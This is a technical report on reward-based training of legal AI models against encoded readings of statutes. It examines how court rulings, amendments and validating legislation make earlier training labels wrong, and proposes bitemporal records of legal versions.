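# Retraining a legal AI model when a court ruling or amendment replaces the reading it was rewarded for

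## How one reading of a statute becomes a training reward

Developers train language models partly on text and partly by reward. To train by reward, they have the model attempt a question many times, a scorer marks the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test suite can mark an attempt without a human. Law has mostly lacked such a scorer, but programmers and lawyers have written parts of statutes as computer programs for decades. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) proposed using such programs to score a legal model during training.

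When programmers write a statute as a program, they fix one reading of it, but the law can later change. Appeals courts reverse lower courts, legislatures amend statutes, and courts sometimes withdraw their own opinions. By then, a model may have been rewarded thousands of times for an answer that is now wrong, and its developers need to know how much of that answer will remain after they train the model on the new one. No published experiment appears to have put a model through this whole sequence, so much of what we can say about it is inferred from related work.

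A *reading* is one interpretation of a legal provision, definite enough to decide a set of cases. An *encoding* is a computer program that applies one reading of a provision to given facts and returns a result. A *verifier* is a program that checks a model's answer, here by comparing it with the encoding's result. *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is further training in which a verifier or other scorer rates answers sampled from the model, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A *superseding event* is a ruling, amendment or other legal act after which a reading no longer governs some or all cases. The *applicable version* is the version and reading of a provision that governs a given case, which need not be the newest.

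### One penalty, two readings

Section 6038 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires Americans who control foreign companies to report on them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and section 6038(b) imposes a penalty on those who don't. The dispute is over whether the IRS may *assess* the penalty, which means entering the debt in its own records. If it may, it can go on to a lien without first suing. Otherwise, the government has to sue in a federal district court. In *Safdieh v. Comm’r*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, acknowledged that the text of section 6038(b) does not specify whether the IRS may assess the penalty.

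In 2023 the US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, held in *Farhy v. Commissioner* that the government must sue to collect section 6038(b) penalties. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed in 2024. Federal Tax Crimes (2026), a practitioner's blog, sets out the chain of cases. According to The Tax Adviser's *DC Circuit holds IRS can assess Sec. 6038(b) penalties*, the appeals court noted that both sides relied on presumptions about penalties in general, and it found authority to assess in the "text, structure, and function" of section 6038. This report calls the Tax Court's interpretation the lawsuit reading and the D.C. Circuit's the assessment reading.

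The reversal did not bind the Tax Court everywhere. When an appeals court reverses one of its decisions, the Tax Court reconsiders the question. If it still thinks it was right, it keeps its view until the Supreme Court decides, except in cases whose appeal would go to a court that has ruled the other way. The Tax Adviser's *Tax Court again holds Sec. 6038(b)(1) penalties not assessable* explains this exception, known as the *Golsen* rule. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Mukhi v. Commissioner* (2024), any appeal would have gone to the Eighth Circuit, which at that time had published no ruling on the question, and the judges kept the lawsuit reading. Sixteen of the 17 who took part joined the opinion, according to an application to the Supreme Court in *Safdieh v. Commissioner* (2026). The application is for more time to seek review of the Second Circuit's ruling of February 27, 2026, which adopted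 the assessment reading, so the question may still be open.

Suppose a New Yorker owes the section 6038(b) penalty for a missing report, and someone asks a model whether the IRS may assess it. The Tax Court would have said no in January 2026 but yes in March, because an appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which ruled in February that the IRS may assess the penalty. In March, the Tax Court would still have said no for a taxpayer in a circuit that had not ruled on the question. The applicable reading therefore depends on the date and where the taxpayer lives. Whether the February ruling also covers assessments the IRS made before it is a separate legal question.

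Other tax readings have changed faster. Section 1402(a)(13) exempts a "limited partner" from self-employment tax on a share of the partnership's profits, but doesn't define the term. In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that partners qualified if they had limited liability under state law, however much they took part in the business (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects ‘Passive Investor’ Test for Limited Partner Exception*, 2026). In August it withdrew that opinion in *K Alain, L.L.L.P. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026) and held that a limited partner must be "a partner who plays no significant role in managing or running a business" (quoted in KPMG, 2026). In September the Second Circuit adopted a test requiring limited liability and no control or managerial authority over the partnership, which Mondaq's *Limited In Name Only* describes as stricter still.

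The January reading would have been easy to encode because it depended on one yes-or-no fact. For a limited partner who ran the firm and took a $100,000 share, the program would have returned $0. Under the August test, the same share is taxable at the 15.3 percent rate given in Mondaq's *Second Circuit Furthers Circuit Split By Affirming Functional Test For “Limited Partner”*, so the tax could be as much as $15,300. The August test is also harder to encode, because somebody has to judge what a significant role is before the program can run. This superseding event therefore changed both the facts the program needs and the answer it returns. The penalty in *Farhy* is easier to follow through training because each reading gives a plain yes or no.

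### Writing a reading as a program

Catala is a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed for statutes. When programmers list cases, they usually put the specific ones first and leave a catch-all for the end. Statutes run the other way: the general rule comes first, and later paragraphs carve exceptions out of it, sometimes many pages on. Catala keeps the statute's order by using default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception displaces it. Its basic expression has the form

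⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

where the e's are exceptions, j is the condition of the general rule and c is the general rule's conclusion. The program looks at the exceptions first, and there are four ways it can come out:

- exactly one exception yields a value, and that value is the result;
- no exception yields a value and j is true, so the result is c;
- no exception yields a value and j is false, so the result is empty, meaning that the expression has no answer for these facts;
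- two or more exceptions yield values, and the program stops with a conflict error.

Merigoux and colleagues work through section 121 of the Code, which leaves part of the gain from selling a main home untaxed. The general cap is $250,000, but a later paragraph replaces it with $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. If the programmer marks the higher cap as an exception, a qualifying couple with a gain of $300,000 owes no tax on it, while a single seller with the same gain can exclude only $250,000. If the programmer forgets to mark the exception, both caps apply to the couple, neither takes priority, and the program halts.

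Programmers who encode even an uncontroversial provision must settle points that its text leaves implicit. Section 121 requires two years of ownership and two years of use. Catala has no built-in year, so Merigoux and colleagues wrote 730 days, following a Treasury regulation. They also made explicit that the periods of ownership and use need not overlap. They recommend that a programmer and a lawyer do such work together.

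The penalty can be encoded in the same form. For the lawsuit reading, a natural encoding takes "the IRS may not assess a penalty" as the general rule and adds an exception for each provision that authorises assessment. In *Mukhi* the Tax Court found no such provision for section 6038(b), so the general rule applies. The assessment reading has at least two possible encodings. The programmer can add section 6038(b) to the exceptions, which fits the D.C. Circuit's reasoning from that particular section, or reverse the general rule so that the IRS may assess any penalty unless a provision forbids it. Both programs return "yes" for the New Yorker, but they can give different answers for another penalty on which the Code is silent. The ruling on section 6038(b) therefore does not by itself determine what the new encoding should be.

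Someone has to choose a reading before training starts, because the program can't produce a reward if the question is left open. If both readings are encoded as exceptions of equal rank, the program returns a conflict error, and the verifier has no value to compare an answer with. Merigoux and colleagues treat this error as a sign of a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law, while Heydari and Leowald treat it as a flag for an ambiguity that needs legal judgment.

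### From a result to an update

In the simplest arrangement the verifier gives 1 to an answer that matches the encoding's result and 0 to any other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, turns these scores into a change in the model. For each question the model produces a group of answers, and GRPO computes an advantage for each one:

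Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are calculated from the rewards in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose the model answers the New Yorker's question eight times, six times with "no, the government must sue" and twice with "yes, the IRS may assess". Under the lawsuit reading, each "no" earns a reward of 1 and each "yes" earns 0, so the mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each "no" has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58 and each "yes" has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. Under the assessment reading, the rewards swap, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same.

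| Sampled answer | Number | Advantage under the lawsuit reading | Advantage under the assessment reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, the government must sue | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Yes, the IRS may assess | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

Each advantage has the same size in both columns but the opposite sign. The eight answers are also the same, so the choice of encoding alone determines which way training moves the model.

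The calculation also shows that the reward conveys little of the law to the model. Under the lawsuit reading, a "no" that discusses *Farhy*, *Mukhi* and the *Golsen* rule gets +0.58, and so does a "no" that rests on a misquoted statute. If the question leaves out the date and the taxpayer's home, the reward does not train the model to treat "no" as anything but a fixed fact about section 6038(b). When all eight answers agree, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to training, which matters later if the model gives the old answer so consistently that it no longer produces the new one.

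### Rewarding the program instead of the answer

Heydari and Leowald would have the model itself write the encoding, translating a provision into a formal language that extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and operators for dates. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every operation applies to the right kind of object (type-checking) and looks for inputs that have no defined output. It also passes stated constraints, such as "the tax owed is never negative", to a solver. For each constraint, the solver either proves that no input breaks it or returns an input that does.

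The reward has three tiers. A program that type-checks and passes its test suite earns full marks, one that type-checks but fails its assertion checks earns partial credit, and one that does not type-check earns nothing. Heydari and Leowald would derive the tests from legal commentary and worked examples, and would add a score for how closely the program's exceptions mirror the statute's structure. Training would begin from a seed corpus of expert encodings, each checked by the kernel and paired with its source text. For each provision, the model samples a group of programs and GRPO compares them. Legal experts review groups with mixed or uncertain outcomes, and their corrections enlarge the corpus and the test suite for the next round.

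The kernel would certify an encoding of either the lawsuit reading or the assessment reading of the penalty, because both would type-check and return an answer for every input. For the penalty, then, its output is not the "perfect reward signal" that Heydari and Leowald call it. Only a test that contains the expected answer can distinguish the two encodings, and that answer depends on when the commentary it comes from was written. A test drawn from an article on the Tax Court's 2023 decision would favour the lawsuit encoding, while one drawn from an article on the Second Circuit's ruling would favour the assessment encoding for a New Yorker.

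The paper concedes that a program may encode the wrong rule. It also argues that verification can cover more of the law over time because precedent keeps settling open questions, as in the Supreme Court's Commerce Clause cases. This argument has some merit, but in *Farhy* and the limited-partner cases a court's answer was undone, in one instance by the same court seven months later.

How well the scheme would train a model is unknown. Heydari and Leowald say that they offer a theoretical foundation and have not benchmarked the scheme against legal AI that works without a verifier. To support the feasibility of the translation step, they cite work by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, in which 88.8 percent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. That figure does not measure whether the code states the law correctly.

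The nearest experiment, *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), has 6,232 tasks from federal tax, airline baggage rules, immigration appeals and state housing law. In one set-up, the model turns the rules and the facts of a case into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and an interpreter runs it. On the hardest tax calculations, which required an answer within one dollar, the best model scored 44.4 percent. Many of the failing programs ran cleanly but returned a wrong result, so a reward for well-formed code would not have caught these errors.

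Dou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, with worked examples and reinforcement learning. Its Prolog improved, but its accuracy on the tasks rose only modestly, and the team concludes that current reinforcement learning methods still fail to solve them reliably. This result comes from one model, and newer ones may do better. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up the statutes as they worked, which improved the best results but often made weaker models worse at the calculations.

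DeonticBench uses only appeal decisions from 2022 to 2025 for its immigration tasks, to stay within a relatively consistent body of precedent, because newer decisions can modify existing interpretations. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a model trained on such labels learns the precedents of those four years, and the score does not show when they lapse.

### Rewards that check citations

A reward can tie a model to the law as of a particular date even if nobody encodes the statute. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on legal questions whose answers they extracted from judicial documents. Their primary reward uses measures such as accuracy against those answers. They also used six auxiliary rewards, one at a time, and dropped each when the score on a separate development set stopped improving. One of the six is "Statute Authenticity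 Verification".

Checking that a cited provision is genuine requires a list of genuine provisions, compiled on a particular date. If a legislature later renumbers an article, a check against the old list will keep rewarding the old citation and will reject the new one as invented. Updating the list lets the check register some amendments, but not a court's new reading of a provision, because a ruling leaves the list unchanged. Section 6038(b) has been genuine throughout, so a model that answers the New Yorker with "no" and one that answers with "yes" can both cite it and receive the same score.

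The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that a trained model may learn the older law mostly from supervised training rather than from rewards. Before any of this training, their smaller Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.6406 on a statutory-law benchmark. Supervised training on reference answers and reasoning raised the average to 0.7667, and the reward stage raised it to 0.7786, so the supervised stage produced about ten times as much of the gain as the rewards. If developers of a model built this way replace only the verifier after a ruling, they change the source of the smaller gain, but the model has already learned from reference answers drawn from earlier judgments.

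## What a later ruling or amendment does to earlier answers

Before correcting reference answers drawn from old judgments, developers have to find out which ones a new ruling or amendment has made wrong. Courts in the United States, England and Australia generally treat a ruling as a statement of what the law already was, so it can make an answer wrong for events years earlier. Legislatures usually change the law from a particular date, so an amendment leaves most old answers right for events before then. In what follows, a *label* is the answer that an encoding or a set of training data gives for one case.

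### Rulings apply to earlier events

In 1986 the trucking company Roadway Express fired two garage mechanics, Rivers and Davison. They sued, alleging that it had fired them because of their race, under section 1981, an 1866 civil rights provision on the right to "make and enforce contracts". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then read section 1981 as covering discriminatory firings. In June 1989, before the trial began, the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* that the section does not cover most conduct after the parties have made a contract. In November 1991 Congress amended the section to cover the ending of contracts.

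In *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994), the US Supreme Court applied *Patterson*'s 1989 reading of section 1981 to the 1986 firings. The Court explained that an interpretation states "what the statute meant before as well as after the decision". In a footnote, it rejected the idea that *Patterson* had "changed" the law in the Sixth Circuit. It said *Patterson* had settled what section 1981 had always meant, and that the appeals courts had misread the statute.

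Suppose a model had been trained in 1988 on a label saying that section 1981 covers a discriminatory firing in Ohio in 1986. The label correctly predicted what the local courts would do. After June 1989 it was wrong, although the facts and the text of the statute had not changed. The 1991 amendment did not make it right again, though "yes" is correct for a firing in December 1991. Developers therefore have to decide whether a label records how a court would have ruled on a given day or what the law required of the employer. A later ruling leaves the first kind of label true but can make the second kind false from the start.

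A later ruling can also apply to tax already paid. Virginia once taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own retired employees. After the US Supreme Court struck down a similar Michigan tax in 1989, federal retirees in Virginia claimed refunds for earlier years. Virginia's courts refused because they read the Michigan ruling as applying only to the future. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court disagreed and held that once it has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must give that rule "full retroactive effect in all cases still open on direct review", whether the events came before or after the ruling.

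English law takes a similar view. *Kleinwort Benson v. Lincoln City Council* (1998) concerned a bank that had paid local councils under interest-rate swaps that lawyers generally thought valid. The House of Lords, then the highest court, later ruled that councils had no power to make such contracts. In the bank's case, it held by three votes to two that the bank had paid under a mistake of law and could claim the money back. The two dissenters thought that a payer who follows the law as everybody understands it is not mistaken at the time. The majority's view matches the label that records the law, while the dissenters' view matches the label that records a court's likely ruling on the day.

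The principle holds even when people relied on a decision of the country's highest court. In 2004 the High Court of Australia upheld the detention of non-citizens whom the government had no real prospect of removing, and in 2023 it overruled that decision. Safwat Abdel-Hady had been in such detention since July 2022, and the government argued that officers who follow binding High Court authority should not be liable for false imprisonment. According to Mondaq's *High Court Rejects Novel Commonwealth Defence To Unlawful Immigration Detention*, the High Court rejected this defence in 2026 because the 2023 ruling had declared what the law had always been. If a model had answered in August 2022 that his detention was lawful, its answer would have been wrong even though it matched the highest authority available at the time.

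This also bears on whether the Second Circuit's February 2026 ruling on the section 6038(b) penalty covers earlier IRS assessments. *Harper* is about the Supreme Court's own rulings, but the reasoning in *Rivers* also applies to an appeals court that interprets a statute for its own circuit. By that reasoning, the IRS already had the power to assess the New Yorker's penalty in 2025, even though the Tax Court would have said then that it did not. Correcting the label only for questions about events after February 2026 would leave the labels for older cases wrong.

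### Limits on how far back a ruling applies

*Harper* covers cases "still open on direct review", meaning those a court can still decide through ordinary trial and appeal. A ruling does not by itself reopen a final judgment. A taxpayer who lost in 2015 and did not appeal generally remains bound by that result, even if a higher court later adopts the reading she argued for.

Time limits have a similar effect on tax. The IRS usually has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax, and a year within that limit is called an *open year*. When the Fifth Circuit replaced its limited-partner test in August 2026, the change therefore mattered for a partner's 2024 tax as well as for later years. For 2012, the IRS would normally be too late. The new reading changes the answer to whether the partner owed the tax for 2012, but the IRS still can't assess it. Developers who relabel old cases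 have to check which of these two questions each training example uses.

A ruling can also leave the remedy open. In *Harper*, the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to choose between full refunds and some other order that would retroactively make the tax non-discriminatory. A verifier could properly change its answer to "was the tax lawful?" from yes to no, but it would go beyond the ruling by changing its answer to "is this retiree owed a refund?" to yes in every case.

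Courts have sometimes tried to apply a new rule only to future events, which lawyers call *prospective overruling*. In her *Harper* dissent, which the O'Connor Institute reproduces, Justice O'Connor distinguished *pure* prospectivity, where the new rule applies to no earlier events, even those of the parties before the court, from *selective* prospectivity, where it applies to some earlier events, depending on fairness. The *Harper* majority ruled out the selective form for federal law, but O'Connor argued that no decision had ruled out the pure form. If a court uses the pure form, old labels remain right for old events, much as they do after an ordinary amendment, so somebody has to read the opinion before updating them.

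The Supreme Court may also abandon a method of interpretation without withdrawing the readings reached under it. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but said that earlier holdings upholding particular agency actions still stand as precedent, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a reason to overrule them. A label drawn from one of those holdings therefore survived the change of method. A label that rests only on an agency interpretation that no court has upheld is more open to challenge. The 730-day count in the home-sale encoding comes from a Treasury regulation, and a court could no longer defer to such a regulation merely because the statute was ambiguous.

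### Two readings can be correct at once

When one circuit adopts a new reading, the old one may remain correct in another. This happens in the Tax Court under the *Golsen* rule, which the court adopted in *Golsen v. Commissioner* (1970) because it saw little point in issuing a judgment that the court of appeals was certain to reverse.

The correct Tax Court labels are therefore "yes" for the New Yorker and "no" for a taxpayer in a circuit that has not ruled. A federal district court in that circuit could adopt either reading, because neither the Tax Court nor another circuit binds it.

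If the training questions state where the taxpayer lives, the model can learn from these two labels that the answer depends on the circuit. If the questions omit the location and half come from each kind of circuit, the model can't tell the cases apart. "Yes" and "no" then both earn an average reward of 0.5, and updates from the two kinds of cases favor opposite answers.

A later ruling can also end the split. If the Supreme Court took up *Safdieh* and adopted the lawsuit reading, the New Yorker's label would return to "no", including for assessments the IRS made while the Second Circuit's ruling stood. If it adopted the assessment reading, the labels in the remaining circuits would change instead.

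### Amendments normally run forward

In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), decided together with *Rivers*, the Supreme Court applied a presumption that a new statute does not govern earlier conduct unless Congress clearly meant it to. The mechanics in *Rivers* sought an exception, arguing that Congress had passed the 1991 amendment in response to *Patterson* and wanted to restore the law as most courts had understood it before. The Court was willing to assume that many legislators thought *Patterson* wrong, but still required clear evidence that they meant to change the outcome for earlier events. A legislature that dislikes a ruling may decide to change the law only for the future.

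The Court compared the amendment with a bill that Congress passed in 1990 and the President vetoed. The bill contained the same substantive words and a clause applying them to all proceedings pending on or begun after the date of *Patterson*. If it had become law, the mechanics could have relied on it, because their case was pending when *Patterson* was decided in June 1989. A program that encoded only the substantive words would have given the same answer under both texts, and that answer would have been wrong under one of them.

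Such a clause is a *transitional provision*, which sets out how a change in the law applies to cases that arose before the change but are not yet resolved. It may depend on when the event happened, when the claim was filed, or whether a case was pending on a certain day. The 1990 clause depended on the proceedings, so two workers fired on the same day could have had different rights if only one still had a case in court. An encoding whose only date is the firing date could not distinguish them.

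Amendments and rulings can also follow one another on the same question. In June 2026 the High Court of Australia held that money a trust sets aside for a company but does not pay out is not by itself a loan under one tax provision. The Commissioner of Taxation had argued that it was. Mondaq's *Bendel* (2026) advises taxpayers to review earlier years and warns that Parliament may amend the provision to adopt the Commissioner's view. If the amendment applies only to future years, a model that had learned the Commissioner's view would need to limit it to those years, because it would still be wrong for earlier ones.

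The table sets out the usual effect of each kind of event. A court or legislature can depart from any of these defaults.

| Superseding event | Earlier answers that become wrong | Dates of the events affected | Courts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal on appeal | Those that follow the reversed decision | Any date, if the case is still open | The appeals court and the courts bound by it |
| Overruling by the highest court | Those that follow the overruled decision | Any date since the provision took effect, if the case is still open | All courts applying that law |
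| Conflicting ruling in another circuit | Those for people whose appeal lies to that circuit | Any date, if the case is still open | That circuit, and the Tax Court in cases appealable to it |
| Prospective amendment | None about earlier events; the old answer is wrong for new ones | From the effective date | All courts applying the statute |
| Retroactive amendment | Those about events in the period the legislature names | From the earlier date it names | All courts applying the statute; its wording decides whether closed cases reopen |
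| Transitional provision | Those about cases that meet its condition | Depends on the event, filing or pending case it names | All courts applying the statute |

The Fifth Circuit's withdrawal of its January 2026 opinion in the limited-partner case should be treated like a reversal, even though the court was withdrawing its own opinion. The January test is not preserved even for the months from January to August, so a model that learned it then learned a label that is now wrong for every open year in that circuit.

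### Whether precedent settles questions for good

If courts steadily settled open questions and left the answers alone, developers would rarely have to train a model out of a reading they had rewarded. Heydari and Leowald argue that courts do this. Their best support is the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent, which does not depend on words having a fixed core of meaning. Horty holds that when a court decides a case, it ranks the reasons on one side above those on the other, and later courts must respect that ranking.

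Suppose a bylaw bans vehicles from a park. A court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its motor and speed endanger pedestrians, and that this danger outweighs its recreational use. A later court must apply the ban to a motorised scooter, because the same two reasons are present. It cannot apply the ban to a child's tricycle, because only the recreational reason is present. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to choose, and its choice adds another ranking of reasons. If courts only add rankings, the number of cases with a forced answer can grow but never shrink.

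Heydari and Leowald give an example from constitutional law. The phrase "economic in nature", part of the test for what Congress may regulate, is vague in the abstract. But since the Supreme Court decided *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), lower courts must treat growing marijuana for personal medical use as economic in nature. They also cite the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that fixed rules guide most of legal life without a fresh judgment in each case. This is a good argument for building encodings, because many disputes do become routine once a court has ruled, and a verifier can score a routine question more safely than an open one.

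Courts also withdraw and reverse rankings, as an example that Heydari and Leowald borrow from Horty shows. In *DiGiovanni v. Traylor Bros.* (1992), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, held that a floating construction platform was not a vessel. When a worker on a dredge, a floating machine that digs up the seabed, later sued his employer in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, his rights depended on whether the dredge was a vessel. The appeals court treated *DiGiovanni* as having settled the question. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the dredge was a vessel, and by the reasoning in *Rivers*, it had been one all along. Heydari and Leowald mention the reversal in a footnote, but it is the most important fact about the case for a model trained on the First Circuit's answer.

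They could fairly reply that the Supreme Court settled the question more firmly than the First Circuit had, and for the whole country. The dredge case supports the claim that more questions get answered over time, but not the further claim that the answer a model has already learned will stay right, and retraining depends on that second claim. Even a highest court's decision may not last, as the Australian detention ruling shows. According to Cooper Grace Ward's *Family Law Duty Exemptions* (2026), the High Court of Australia is now considering whether to revisit a 1981 ruling on a tax exemption for property settlements. Parliament re-enacted the exemption in 1983, but a tribunal still held itself bound by the old ruling because it saw no relevant difference in the new text.

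A new precedent can also replace a clear rule with a vaguer one. The Fifth Circuit did this in August 2026 when it dropped its yes-or-no test for limited partners, and courts will need more cases to work out what a "significant" role in the business means. The question went from mechanical to open, the opposite of the direction Heydari and Leowald expect.

Developers can use Horty's theory to check a database of precedent for conflicts. Under the theory, a body of precedent is inconsistent if it ranks each of two opposing reasons above the other, and Heydari and Leowald note that a solver can search for such pairs. A database holding both *Mukhi* and the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Farhy* could well fail this test, since the two courts resolved the same dispute in opposite ways. Developers could then record which courts each decision binds and test each circuit separately. The check would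 find conflicts already in the database, but it could not predict that a higher court will reverse a ranking that no decision now contradicts.

### A legislature validates a past practice

Australia's dispute over income apportionment combines several of these events, and its outcome doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Youth allowance, a benefit for young people, is payable by the fortnight at a rate that falls as the recipient's income rises. Until December 2020 the statute counted income in the fortnight "in which it is first earned, derived or received". Payslips often covered days in two fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. From the early 1990s to 2020 Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, handled this by *income apportionment*, spreading the pay evenly over the days of the pay period and counting each day's share in the fortnight where it fell.

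The government later accepted that this was "a genuine misinterpretation of the law", in the words of the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that around 5.5 million debts were potentially affected, held by some 3 million people and worth 4.4 billion Australian dollars.

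Matthew Chaplin, a casual worker at a grocery store, brought the test case. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) includes a worked example from his payslips. He received $473.55 on August 14, 2014 for work between August 4 and August 10. One benefit fortnight ended on August 6, and the next began the next day. Nobody could tell which days he had worked.

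Apportionment would divide the week's pay of $473.55 by seven to get $67.65 a day, then count three days ($202.95) in the first fortnight and four days ($270.60) in the second. Chaplin argued that none of the money could count, because nobody could show in which fortnight he had earned it. The department wanted to count all of it in the second fortnight, when he received it. A tribunal also counted it all in the second fortnight, but because it thought he earned a week's pay only on the Sunday.

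The tribunal's reading and the department's produced the same total debt for the year, $806.16. On appeal in 2025, the Full Court of the Federal Court unanimously held that the tribunal had erred in law, because Chaplin earned his pay on the days he worked, but a majority still upheld the figure. A verifier that compared only the final debt would have given the tribunal's mistaken reading the full score.

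Justice Kennett, dissenting in the Full Court, thought the statute must give a "single correct answer" that could not vary with the evidence an official happened to have. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously took the opposite view. It read the provision as an instruction to the official to count income in the fortnight of the earliest event (earning, deriving or receiving) that the official, when making the decision, can be satisfied happened. If Chaplin's timesheets turned up, the same $473.55 might belong to the first fortnight. A faithful encoding of the High Court's reading therefore needs the available evidence as an input, as well as the dates he worked and received the money.

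In 2025 the Parliament of Australia passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*. According to the Department of Social Services' policy guide, the Act validates the past use of apportionment for employment income from July 1, 1991 to December 6, 2020. It also sets a method for any further assessment of those years, so that officials treat the income the same way whenever they assess it. In a digest of the bill, the Parliamentary Library described apportionment as unlawful and found that the explanatory materials gave no clear justification for the retrospective change.

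In 2015, Centrelink would have marked as correct a label saying that an official could validly count $270.60 of Chaplin's pay in the second fortnight. The label was wrong once the government accepted that the practice was unlawful, and the 2025 Act has apparently made it right again, with effect back to 1991, although the facts never changed. The High Court later explained the words that governed the income test before December 2020, and cited the 2025 Act in a footnote. Its ruling does not simply reverse the label again, because Parliament can validate a calculation that those words did not allow.

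The High Court's judgment and the 2025 Act settle different questions about the same payslip. Under the High Court's reading of the old income test, the whole $473.55 belongs in the second fortnight if nobody can show when Chaplin earned it. The 2025 Act determines whether an assessment that used apportionment is valid. Developers who treated the judgment as the newest authority and rewarded only its reading would train a model to call assessments invalid even though the Act had validated them.

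A validating clause also needs different inputs from an ordinary rule. For example, the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes) Act 2025* (2025), an earlier Act on disability pensions, has a clause covering things that officials did, or purported to do, before the clause commenced, on the basis that a person was "not independent" for the purpose of setting the pension rate. An encoding of apportionment's validation would similarly need to include how and when an official made the assessment, which neither a payslip nor the original income test can show.

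Even if a debt is valid, a payment may reduce what the person finally loses. Lye (2026), the head of the department, says that people with debts raised before December 5, 2025 can apply for payments of up to $600 for each eligible debt that apportionment affected. A model therefore needs a different source of law to answer each of three questions: whether Chaplin's assessment stands, how much of his pay counted in a given fortnight, and whether he can claim a payment.

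## How encodings record versions of the law

The right answer about Chaplin's debt changed twice, although the facts of his work and pay stayed the same. An encoding can give the right answer for each period only if programmers store with each rule the date it took effect, the dates of the facts it governs, the date a court or legislature adopted the reading, the courts that must follow it, and the case or Act it rests on.

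### Why one date is not enough

Suppose programmers store each answer about the section 6038(b) penalty with a single start date. In January 2026 the program returns "no" for the New Yorker, because the Tax Court follows the lawsuit reading. In February the Second Circuit adopts the assessment reading, and the programmers can enter the change in two ways.

Developers can add "yes" from February 27, 2026, as they would for an amendment. The program then still returns "no" for a penalty from 2025, although by the reasoning in *Rivers* the IRS could have assessed that penalty all along. Or they can overwrite "no" with "yes" for every year. This corrects the answer for 2025 but erases the answer the program gave in January, so developers can no longer reproduce the scores a model received then.

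Also recording the date on which somebody adopted each reading solves the problem. In the table below, the first column gives the facts that a reading governs and the second gives its adoption date. The amendment in the last row is invented.

| Facts governed | Adopted | Courts | May the IRS assess? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year | 2023 | Tax Court, unless the appeal would go to a circuit that has ruled otherwise | No | *Farhy* (Tax Court) |
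| Any year | 2024 | D.C. Circuit, and Tax Court cases appealable to it | Yes | *Farhy* (D.C. Circuit) |
| Any year | February 27, 2026 | Second Circuit, and Tax Court cases appealable to it | Yes | *Safdieh* |
| Reports due from January 1, 2028 | 2027 | All | No | Amending Act |

To use the table, a program needs the date of the facts, the taxpayer's circuit and a *knowledge date*, the day as of which it should state the law. It ignores every row adopted after the knowledge date. For the New Yorker's 2025 penalty, a knowledge date in January 2026 leaves only the Tax Court's row, so the answer is "no". With a knowledge date in March 2026, the Second Circuit's row applies and the answer is "yes". The invented amendment adds a row for later reports and doesn't change the 2025 answer. Database designers call a table with both kinds of date *bitemporal*.

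The program needs both the court column and the dates to choose a row, because the newest row doesn't always apply. The Tax Court decided *Mukhi* after the D.C. Circuit had reversed *Farhy*, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling still governs a taxpayer whose appeal would go there.

Agencies can also replace an answer for a period that has already begun. The IRS publishes each year's inflation-adjusted tax amounts in a Revenue Procedure, usually in the autumn before the year starts. Revenue Procedure 2017-58 set the amounts for 2018, but in March 2018, after Congress had changed the tax law, the IRS superseded them with Revenue Procedure 2018-18. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) tested ways of choosing the right document for the tax years 2013 to 2023. Choosing the latest document issued before the return was due failed in all 11 years, because that document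 covered the following year. Choosing the document whose text named the right tax year, or its replacement if the IRS had issued one, worked in all 11.

Which knowledge date to use depends on the question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes digital legal instruments that would check an AI agent's acts against legislation and judicial decisions "as in force at the time of the act". This suits judging whether the agent followed the law as people then understood it. But if the agent had advised the New Yorker in January that the IRS could not assess her penalty, a court hearing her case in March would apply the February ruling. A complete record lets the program answer both questions.

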